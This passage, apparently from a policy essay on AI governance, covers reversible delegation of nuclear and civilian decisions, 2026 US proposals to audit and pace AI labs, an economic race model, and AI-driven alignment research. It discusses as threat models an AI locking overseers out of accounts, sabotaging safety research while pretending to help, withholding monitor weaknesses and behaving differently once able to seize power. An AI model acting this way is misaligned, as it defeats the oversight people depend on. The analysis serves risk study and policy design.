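Speed is the most obvious obstacle to undoing a delegation. If harm follows within minutes and people need an hour to notice and intervene, their right to intervene won't prevent it. A slower delegation can become just as hard to undo if the old method is no longer available, for instance because staff have lost their skills or the organisation has sold the equipment.

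Law and contracts can also make a delegation hard to reverse. An army might sign a 20-year agreement for targeting software and then buy weapons that work only with it. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that regulators tend to concentrate on AI systems already in use, when earlier design choices have already had effects that are hard to undo with later laws. Finally, people may lose control of the means to reverse a delegation, as the Ukrainian operators did when hackers changed their passwords. An AI system that manages an organisation's accounts could lock out its overseers in the same way.

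An organisation can check for each of these before it delegates. It can compare how long a decision would take to cause harm with how long people would need to stop it, run the service for a day without the system, and work out what cancelling the contract would cost. It can also try to switch the system off using only equipment and accounts the system does not control. A delegation that fails even one of these tests may be irreversible in practice.

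Speed alone is reason enough not to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A president who gave a machine launch authority on Monday could easily withdraw it on Tuesday, but that would not undo a launch on Monday night.

### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible choices need a higher standard of proof. An irreversible project that looks worthwhile on average may still be a mistake if waiting would bring useful information, because after the choice is made that information comes too late to act on.

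Suppose a government can delegate a task to AI for two periods, and gains 10 units of value from each period in which the system works. After the first period, there is a 10% chance that the government learns the system is untrustworthy. In that case, it loses 200 units if it cannot take the task back and 5 if it can. Keeping the delegation reversible requires a one-time expense of 3 units, perhaps for trained staff and spare equipment.

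| Choice | System proves trustworthy (90%) | System proves untrustworthy (10%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate irreversibly | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 200 = −190 | −1 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Delegate reversibly | 10 + 10 − 3 = 17 | 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 | 15.5 |

Irreversible delegation loses value on average even though it works nine times out of ten. If the chance of finding the system untrustworthy were 7% instead, irreversible delegation would be worth 5.3, and a government that compared it only with never delegating would go ahead, even though waiting would be worth 9.3. Irreversible delegation is better than waiting only if the chance is below 5%. Giving up 3 in value to keep the delegation reversible is better than delegating irreversibly whenever the chance exceeds about 1.5%.

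Waiting is worth 9 only if the government can learn about the system without relying on it, perhaps from tests or another country's experience. If the government can discover the problem only by using the system, it faces the same gamble a period later, with an average value of −10 for the one remaining period. It would decline, so waiting would be worth nothing, and a reversible trial would be the only choice in the table with a positive value.

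The reversible option also depends on people discovering the problem before it does serious damage. Suppose that in half the cases where the system is untrustworthy, people find out only when disaster happens, with the full loss of 200. Reversible delegation is then worth 5.75, which is less than waiting with learning. The two options are worth the same when people find out this late in a third of the bad cases.

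If the decision to launch nuclear weapons were delegated to AI, the first sign of a problem could easily be the disaster itself. Real attacks are too rare to provide a track record, and good performance in simulations may not carry over to a crisis. The benefit of delegation is doubtful, and the possible loss is far larger than 20 times the gain from one period. These reasons justify a flat ban on delegating the launch decision, whereas most uses of AI call for reversible trials.

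Early warning lies somewhere in between. A government could run an AI system alongside its existing sensors for years and compare their reports without acting on the AI's. This would show how often the system gives false alarms, but it would provide little evidence of whether the system would recognise a real attack.

### How one limit reduces several risks

Requiring a person to make launch decisions makes an AI takeover harder, because a misaligned system that wanted to use nuclear weapons would first have to deceive or recruit someone. In the worked example, this would lower the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. The requirement also keeps rulers dependent on officers who might refuse to launch.

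Nuclear accidents can happen without misaligned AI. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed it. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine, so this case does not prove that people are reliable in such moments. But Petrov had knowledge that the warning system did not use, and he had time to apply it.

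The rule also eases competitive pressure. If each side believes that a person makes the other's launch decisions, neither has to match a machine's reaction time. Without that belief, a government may fear that a rival's automated forces would destroy its own forces before its leaders could decide what to do.

War makes such fears stronger. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine conflicts other than wars between great powers. One database recorded 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. They describe how fighting could lead governments to delegate more to AI. Time pressure favours quick deployment over careful testing. In a long war, a weakened state may use AI to replace officials and officers in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. Commanders who expect an early advantage to be decisive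 may also adopt systems that are hard to withdraw later.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their analysis. Armies might also be more cautious because they want weapons that behave predictably, and AI that supports officers without replacing them could reduce the danger. The argument is still a reason to settle limits in peacetime. Governments will find it harder to agree once they are at war and one of them stands to gain from speed, although they might also break an existing promise during a war.

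The main argument for delegating launch decisions to machines is deterrence. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a machine that retaliates automatically, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing them. Missile submarines also deter such an attack, and they leave the decision to humans because they can survive and wait for orders. States whose forces are small or easy to find are therefore the most tempted to automate. Helping them make those forces less vulnerable might do more to keep humans in control than a promise not to automate.

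### When AI supplies the information

A leader who sees only an AI system's conclusion may have formal control but little basis for disagreeing. Mennesson and Harjani point out that little data exists to train or test such a system, that an enemy could corrupt the data without detection until a crisis, and that a machine's recommendations can seem more objective than a colleague's opinion. Experienced radiologists have accepted wrong suggestions, and they had more time than a president would have with missiles apparently on the way.

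In November 2026, Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat who works on disarmament, warned that fast AI processing could leave less time to deliberate and to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He added that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex machines as well as the intentions of other states. Faster processing could equally give leaders more time if it detected an attack sooner and they used the extra minutes to think. The outcome depends on procedure as much as on technology.

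Agreement between two warning systems is much stronger evidence of an attack when their errors are unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Attacks are so rare that about 99% of its alarms will be false. If a second, equally accurate system with unrelated errors raises the alarm on the same day, the attack is about 99% likely to be real. But if both systems rely on the same AI model and share all its errors, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance remains about 1%. A leader who sees both alarms could not tell these situations apart without knowing how the systems work.

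An attack would be more likely during a crisis, so a single alarm would be more credible then. Independent evidence would still be needed, which suggests limits more specific than "human control". A government could keep at least one warning channel free of AI, forbid a launch based only on AI-processed evidence, and require that officers who brief the leader can inspect the raw data.

A complete ban on AI in early warning would be harder to defend, because AI might recognise a harmless rocket or a faulty sensor that people would miss. The French, British and American objection to the UN text therefore has some merit. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also wanted more on how AI might help prevent nuclear war. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate added that the text did not address the issues specific to ensuring human control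 over nuclear weapons.

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons is worth having even if automated systems supply much of the information used to make launch decisions. It forces a hostile or faulty system to act through a person, who might notice that something is wrong. How much protection that gives depends on whether the person has other evidence and time to consider it.

### Whether anyone can check

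Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show what software a command centre runs. Nuclear states guard these systems closely, partly because an inspector who learned how they work might also learn how to disable them. Even a full inspection would soon be out of date, since engineers can change software in minutes.

The UN resolution includes no verification and only invites nuclear-armed states to inform others voluntarily about their measures, "without prejudice to national security". The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records Mexico's assurance to delegates that it proposed no new mechanism or process. These concessions did not win over any nuclear-armed state. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had still refused to support it.

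Physical launch steps are easier to check than code. If a launch required two people to turn keys in a circuit with no electronic bypass, a country could show the arrangement to visitors without revealing its war plans. Joint exercises and published procedures would also give some reassurance. None of this would show how AI had shaped the warning that led the two people to turn their keys.

A promise to keep launch decisions in human hands may need little verification, because few leaders want to give up the decision. A president who keeps the promise loses little if a rival cheats, unless automation gives the rival a real military advantage. Promises about early warning are more fragile, because governments have good reasons to want faster analysis and outsiders can't easily distinguish a tool that sorts data from one that effectively decides.

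### Whether the limit would spread

The launch promise is believable because leaders already wanted to keep this power and gave up almost nothing by agreeing to do so. That also makes it a poor precedent for limits on other military AI, which would require them to give up something they want. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks and no firm limits, and that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers left it unclear whether any future rules would be binding.

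The United States has also become warier of broad rules. In 2024 it supported a general UN resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it opposed a similar one, saying the text risked leading to centralised global control of a critical technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that 166 countries voted for the 2025 resolution and only four joined the United States in voting against it. Most governments are therefore willing to discuss wider limits, but those with the most advanced military AI are among the least willing to accept them.

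Civilian delegation is more gradual than a missile launch. A launch is a single dramatic act, so people can name it in a treaty and recognise a violation, whereas a bank hands over its lending decisions through hundreds of small changes, none of which looks like a point of no return. A general rule against "irreversible delegation" would be too vague to enforce. Legislators could apply the tests for irreversibility to particular powers, such as the authority to disconnect parts of a power grid or to change the permissions that allow people to shut a system down.

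This suggests that funding another declaration about launch decisions would add fairly little. Work on independent warning channels, and on rules for delegations that nobody notices, is less advanced and probably has more left to achieve, but it needs cooperation from governments and companies that may see no reason to offer it.

### Authority that expires

Legislators could make some delegations easier to reverse with a *sunset clause*, which ends a legal power on a fixed date unless they renew it. For example, a law might allow an AI system to approve welfare claims for two years. Supporters would then need a majority to extend the power, whereas under an ordinary law critics would need one to remove it. Doubt or deadlock among legislators would therefore make a return to human decisions more likely.

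However, renewal can become a habit. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An AI system that had run smoothly for two years would be even easier to renew, especially if officials could no longer imagine doing the work without it.

A sunset clause deals only with legal lock-in. If an agency has dismissed its caseworkers by the renewal date, ending the system's authority would also end the service, so legislators would have little choice but to renew it. In the two-period example, they would have the legal right to withdraw but would not have invested the 3 units that make withdrawal practical, so an untrustworthy system would still cause them a loss of 200. A useful clause would allow renewal only after a recent exercise in which people did the work without AI, and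 would set a renewal period shorter than the time it takes to lose the necessary skills and equipment. The people who enforce the expiry would also need to control the system's access themselves.

In nuclear command, the expiry clause should apply to permissions to use AI for warning and advice, while the ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons should stay permanent. A fixed expiry date could fall in the middle of a crisis or give an enemy a convenient moment to attack. Officers should therefore practise working without the AI before that date, and the existing sensors should keep running throughout so that the country can still detect an attack after the permission ends.

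## US proposals of 2026 to pace and audit AI development

Fixed renewal dates and exercises without AI take time, which companies and governments are reluctant to spend when they think a rival is about to overtake them. Racing raises the risk of AI takeover because a developer that wants to release first has a reason to shorten its safety tests. It also raises structural risk because companies and armies that fear falling behind hand work over to AI before they know how to take it back. Slowing the race is one of the few measures that might reduce both risks.

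Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how an AI race puts pressure on states. Governments cannot count a rival's AI the way they count missiles, and tests of what AI can do are often inaccurate, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One that believes it is losing may automate military decisions, including nuclear ones. Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. If so, an American effort to win the race could start it.

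### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

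The economist Li Gan summarises the companies' duties in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a team that makes sure the controls work. It also promises to use an independent outside auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

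The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have held its first board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

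Auditing mainly addresses takeover. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The July incident at AISI involved behaviour of this kind, so auditing for it would be useful. But each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to avoid a damning report. Gan also notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

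The accord does almost nothing about dependence, because its duties fall on developers rather than on the hospitals, banks and ministries that hand work to AI. It could even slightly worsen power concentration, because the six large companies that meet to write standards might choose ones that smaller rivals find hard to satisfy. Gan mentions that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

All of these promises are voluntary, and the accord sets no penalties for breaking them. It suggests only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

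### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when a model's unintended actions harmed outsiders. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties.

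It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would keep people involved in the work where a misaligned system could do the most damage, though it might hold back safety research that relies on AI.

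The draft would affect dependence mostly through liability. A developer that has to pay for its model's mistakes may discourage customers from using the model unsupervised, or charge them more for doing so. But the draft would not require customers to keep staff who can work without AI. It would also give a great deal of power to the Commerce Secretary, who could stop a company's product and might be tempted to favour political allies. Civil courts and stricter state laws would limit that power somewhat.

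**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the control over releases that the Trump administration already exercises. Independent organisations, rather than government staff, would verify that models were safe. Approval at release gives little protection against models that a company keeps for its own use, and developers' strongest models are often ones they have not yet released. Licensing could also help large companies, which can more easily afford to apply. The scheme, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would not preserve human skills or limit what customers delegate.

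**The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards, though it too relies on independent verifiers. The original version, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a co-sponsor, combined audits and incident reports with duties that varied by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. This spreads authority more widely but may have lost the bill Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. Evidence from audits and incident reports would help people study misalignment, but the bill would again leave customers to deal with dependence.

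None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its only Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy. Earlier AI bills moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

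Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

### An economic model of the race

In Gan's model, three racing companies also take eighteen months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a period Gan calls the takeoff. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the day such a takeoff began, most of the Act's rules would arrive as the takeoff ended.

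In the model, each company, or "lab", divides its computing power between capability research, which makes models stronger, safety research and customers. Gan fixes safety research at 5%, so the lab chooses only how much to spend on capability research, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose. The danger of a catastrophe at any moment is

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

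where h is the danger of having a model of the current strength in use, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. Delay lets labs reach each stage with more knowledge, but it also makes them spend longer there.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's chances. A lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win.

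Gan then works out how much safer a month's delay would have to make the takeoff before labs would accept it. Safety here means a fall in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. If all the labs slow down together, they lose only because their profits arrive later, so a fall of 0.25% a month is enough. A lab that decides alone has two more reasons to hurry. Slowing down protects its rivals too, but it counts only its own third of that benefit, which triples the required fall to 0.75%. It also gives the others a better chance at the prize, which adds 7.5 points. With N labs, the requirement rises from r to

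Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ is how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. For three labs this comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
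| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, early finish matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, early finish does not matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

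The share of the race attributed to the reward for finishing early depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the reward first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If labs first take full account of the danger their research creates for everyone, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the reward afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The causes multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to any reward for speed.

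Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could still make labs safer. If they led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

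A fall from 75% to 53.6% would still be a large improvement, equal to most of what a one-year delay under a common rule achieves. But the accord does not require any particular amount of safety research, so nobody knows how much of that improvement to expect. An auditor's warning might also delay a release, even though the accord does not penalise a company that ignores it. Gan's model does not include this effect.

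These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of κ that makes labs devote half their computing power to capability research, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, and the prize accounts for 44% of the improvement on average rather than 65%. If the starting chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed. The advantage of a common rule over one lab's restraint seems to depend less on such choices than any single percentage does.

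### What slowing down could buy

A slower pace gives alignment researchers time to learn before systems become more dangerous. In Gan's model, the first 12 months of joint delay reduce risk by 28 percentage points, or more than two points a month, and the next 39 months reduce it by about one point a month. A government that could never impose a five-year slowdown might therefore still reduce risk substantially with a one-year limit.

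All of this depends on whether researchers learn anything useful in the extra time. In Gan's model, if safety research added no knowledge, delay would only expose people to existing systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Funding alignment research and limiting the pace of development therefore reinforce each other, so a funder who supports one has a reason to support the other.

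Institutions also need time to train staff for emergencies and to decide, before officials depend on a government's AI, who may change its goals.

The third benefit is time to gather evidence. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the growth in capability takes about three months and contains three quarters of the danger. AISI published its investigation of the July incident in October, so an inquiry of the same length would last for that whole period. With more time, people could find out whether an incident reflects a deeper problem, and perhaps how often deep dependence leads to a lasting loss of influence. Waiting was worthwhile in the two-period example of delegation because it allowed this kind of learning.

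### Enforcement, outsiders and AI already in use

A rule on speed needs strong enforcement. Gan finds that any lab would do better by exceeding the pace the rule sets, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. Inspectors would have to check how much computing power each developer uses and for what. They could leak or misuse the trade secrets they learn, and anyone who wanted lasting power would want to control an authority able to halt any large AI project.

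Gan's model shows how sharply reducing the risk of AI takeover can conflict with preventing concentrated power. Two labs race less hard than three, and the same formula implies that a single lab would choose the safest pace, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger it created. A regulator who considered only takeover might therefore welcome mergers that left one company in control of advanced AI. A common rule for several labs is nearly as safe and keeps power more divided, provided that the authority enforcing it answers to courts and legislators.

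Developers outside the rule would benefit from it. When one of Gan's three labs alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what would be achieved if all three labs slowed to the same pace. The lab that slowed would also finish about four years after the others, and under Gan's formula would then have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. A company in that position could expect its restraint to make everyone moderately safer but reduce its own future influence.

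The same problem arises between countries. An American law would bind American developers, and a long enough slowdown would let foreign ones catch up. This objection is weaker if Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't racing, since it may then have less reason to exploit the slowdown, but a government's intentions can change. An international agreement would solve more of the problem but require more intrusive checks, including inspections that governments may fear would reveal military secrets.

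Slowing research does not by itself address the AI that people already use, and it could even deepen their dependence on it. In Gan's racing scenario, customers receive 45% of the labs' computing power and have 18 months to build their work around AI. Under the common rule, they receive nearly 95% and have 69 months. Real companies might build fewer data centres instead, and organisations can plan better when the technology changes more slowly. Still, cheap and plentiful access to good AI gives organisations a strong reason to replace staff, and enough extra dependence could cancel the gain from fewer takeover attempts, as it did in the worked example. A limit on the pace of research is therefore better if combined with rules on critical uses, such as requiring hospitals and power companies to practise working without AI.

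Ending a pause could be dangerous because AI progress could then be faster than before. If companies keep buying chips during a 12-month halt, they will have four times as much computing power when it ends. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit what companies put into development as well as how fast their models improve. Capping growth in computing capacity could reduce the acceleration after a pause.

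### Whether competition can reward safety

Competition can reward care as well as speed. A bank will pay more for an AI system that does not invent figures or leak its customers' data, so a developer can win business by being careful. Economists use market models of safety investment to study when this works. If it works well, a rule that slowed every developer to the same pace would remove part of a careful company's advantage.

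In Gan's model, each lab's chance of winning the prize depends only on when it finishes. If finishing early mattered half as much, perhaps because customers preferred to wait for a safer product, the labs would cut capability research from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. That is about as good as a one-year delay under a common rule, and it would not require inspecting data centres.

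Sharing discoveries would also weaken the reward for speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publication would also spread power more widely. But a lab that kept some findings private or published them late would regain an advantage, and foreign rivals would learn all the published findings too.

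Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. They notice when an assistant makes mistakes, but they cannot easily tell whether a model would behave differently once it had the chance to seize power. Published audits could help, so requiring companies to release the results would make the accord more useful with little added burden. Even then, customers would mostly pay for protection against harm to themselves. A company that prevents a worldwide catastrophe protects its competitors' customers as much as its own, but cannot charge its competitors' customers for it.

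## Using AI systems to do safety research

Slowing AI development would reduce risk mainly by giving alignment researchers more time. Developers hope to get much of the same benefit by having AI systems do the research faster. If AI could finish a year of alignment work in a month, researchers might learn how to align powerful models before anyone built them, without any company having to slow down. This may be the fastest way to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But the people responsible for safety would then depend on the systems they have to check, and a misaligned system doing this work would have an unusually good chance to protect its goals.

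### How much research AI already does

Developers use AI for research through *internal deployment*, which means making a model available only inside the organisation that built it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note that companies use their most advanced models internally first, and that outsiders know very little about this use. They examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that "deploy" could usually cover internal use as well as public release. Regulators might therefore already have some authority over internal deployment, but only if courts accept that reading.

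OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives its latest estimates of how often the company's coding agents, which write and run code, finish research tasks without human help. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so these figures don't isolate improvements in the agents.

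OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that delegating work to agents would already be hard to reverse.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

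The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't weigh all the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

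Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for *training* did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also use computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers have more ideas has a reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

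Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If the same relationship holds for safety research, ten times as much AI labour produces only about 3.5 times as much progress unless safety teams also get more computing power.

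Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

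In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the acceleration threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. Acting on expectations gives a company an earlier warning, but also a lot of freedom to decide when the warning applies.

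There is much less evidence on safety research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best example, a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves.

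That is a large advantage, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents could improve quickly because correct answers existed and the researchers could score every attempt, which is not true of the hardest alignment problems.

### Whether aligned AI would improve its own alignment

Davidson's doubts about gradual disempowerment depend partly on how much safety research AI can do. The scenario requires AI that is persistently but not severely misaligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that this state may not last, because people would have millions of superintelligent AI systems work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person.

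Davidson expects one of two outcomes from using AI systems to do safety research. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, they produce better-aligned successors, which make more progress in turn. If they are too misaligned, the work stalls, perhaps because they sabotage it while pretending to help. Davidson also describes a case in between, in which the systems aim only for the reward on each task. They don't aim to solve alignment, but they don't obstruct people who try to improve their oversight of the systems. He thinks people would probably notice this and try to correct it, though he accepts that the problem could persist.

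A toy model illustrates what the argument requires. In it, a flaw is any way in which an AI system departs from its intended goals. Each system inherits its predecessor's flaws and gains four new ones because it is more capable. A system with F flaws can remove 10 − F flaws from its successor, or none if F is ten or more. The tipping point is six flaws, where a system removes exactly as many as its successor gains.

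| Case | Flaws at the start | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the tipping point | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Just above the tipping point | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Six new flaws per generation instead of four | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| People ensure that at least five flaws are removed | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Small differences at the start lead to opposite results, as Davidson expects. Faster progress can turn success into failure, because models that gain more ability in each generation may also gain more flaws. In the last case, people can prevent this without solving alignment themselves, by guaranteeing a minimum amount of repair until the AI is aligned well enough to do better.

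The middle state can last if repair depends less on how well aligned the AI is. Suppose each generation removes half of all flaws, including the new ones, regardless of how many it has itself. The number then settles at four whether it starts at five or seven. This could happen if people can't check half of the work at all but can easily check the other half, so that even an indifferent system has to do that half properly. A lasting middle state is therefore more likely, and Davidson's two outcomes less likely, the more the quality of research depends on what people can verify rather than on the AI's own motives.

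### Which results people can verify

Some alignment research is easy to check because anyone can repeat it. If an AI system reports that a monitor misses a certain kind of attack, a person can confirm this by running the attack. A report that the monitor has no weaknesses is much harder to confirm, since the system may not have searched hard enough or may have found a weakness and withheld it. So people can more readily trust AI to find problems than to certify that there are none.

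Sabotage is also easier to spot in capability research than in safety research. If an AI secretly did bad work on a faster training method, its developer could see that training was no faster. If it did bad work on a test for deception, every model might pass, which would also happen if the test worked and the models were honest.

Other parts of the work require judgement about questions such as which problems matter and whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it has a real chance to seize power. Anthropic has some evidence on how well models make smaller judgements. It found 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and it asked models what they would have done next. The best model in April 2026 proposed a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, where the researcher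 had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

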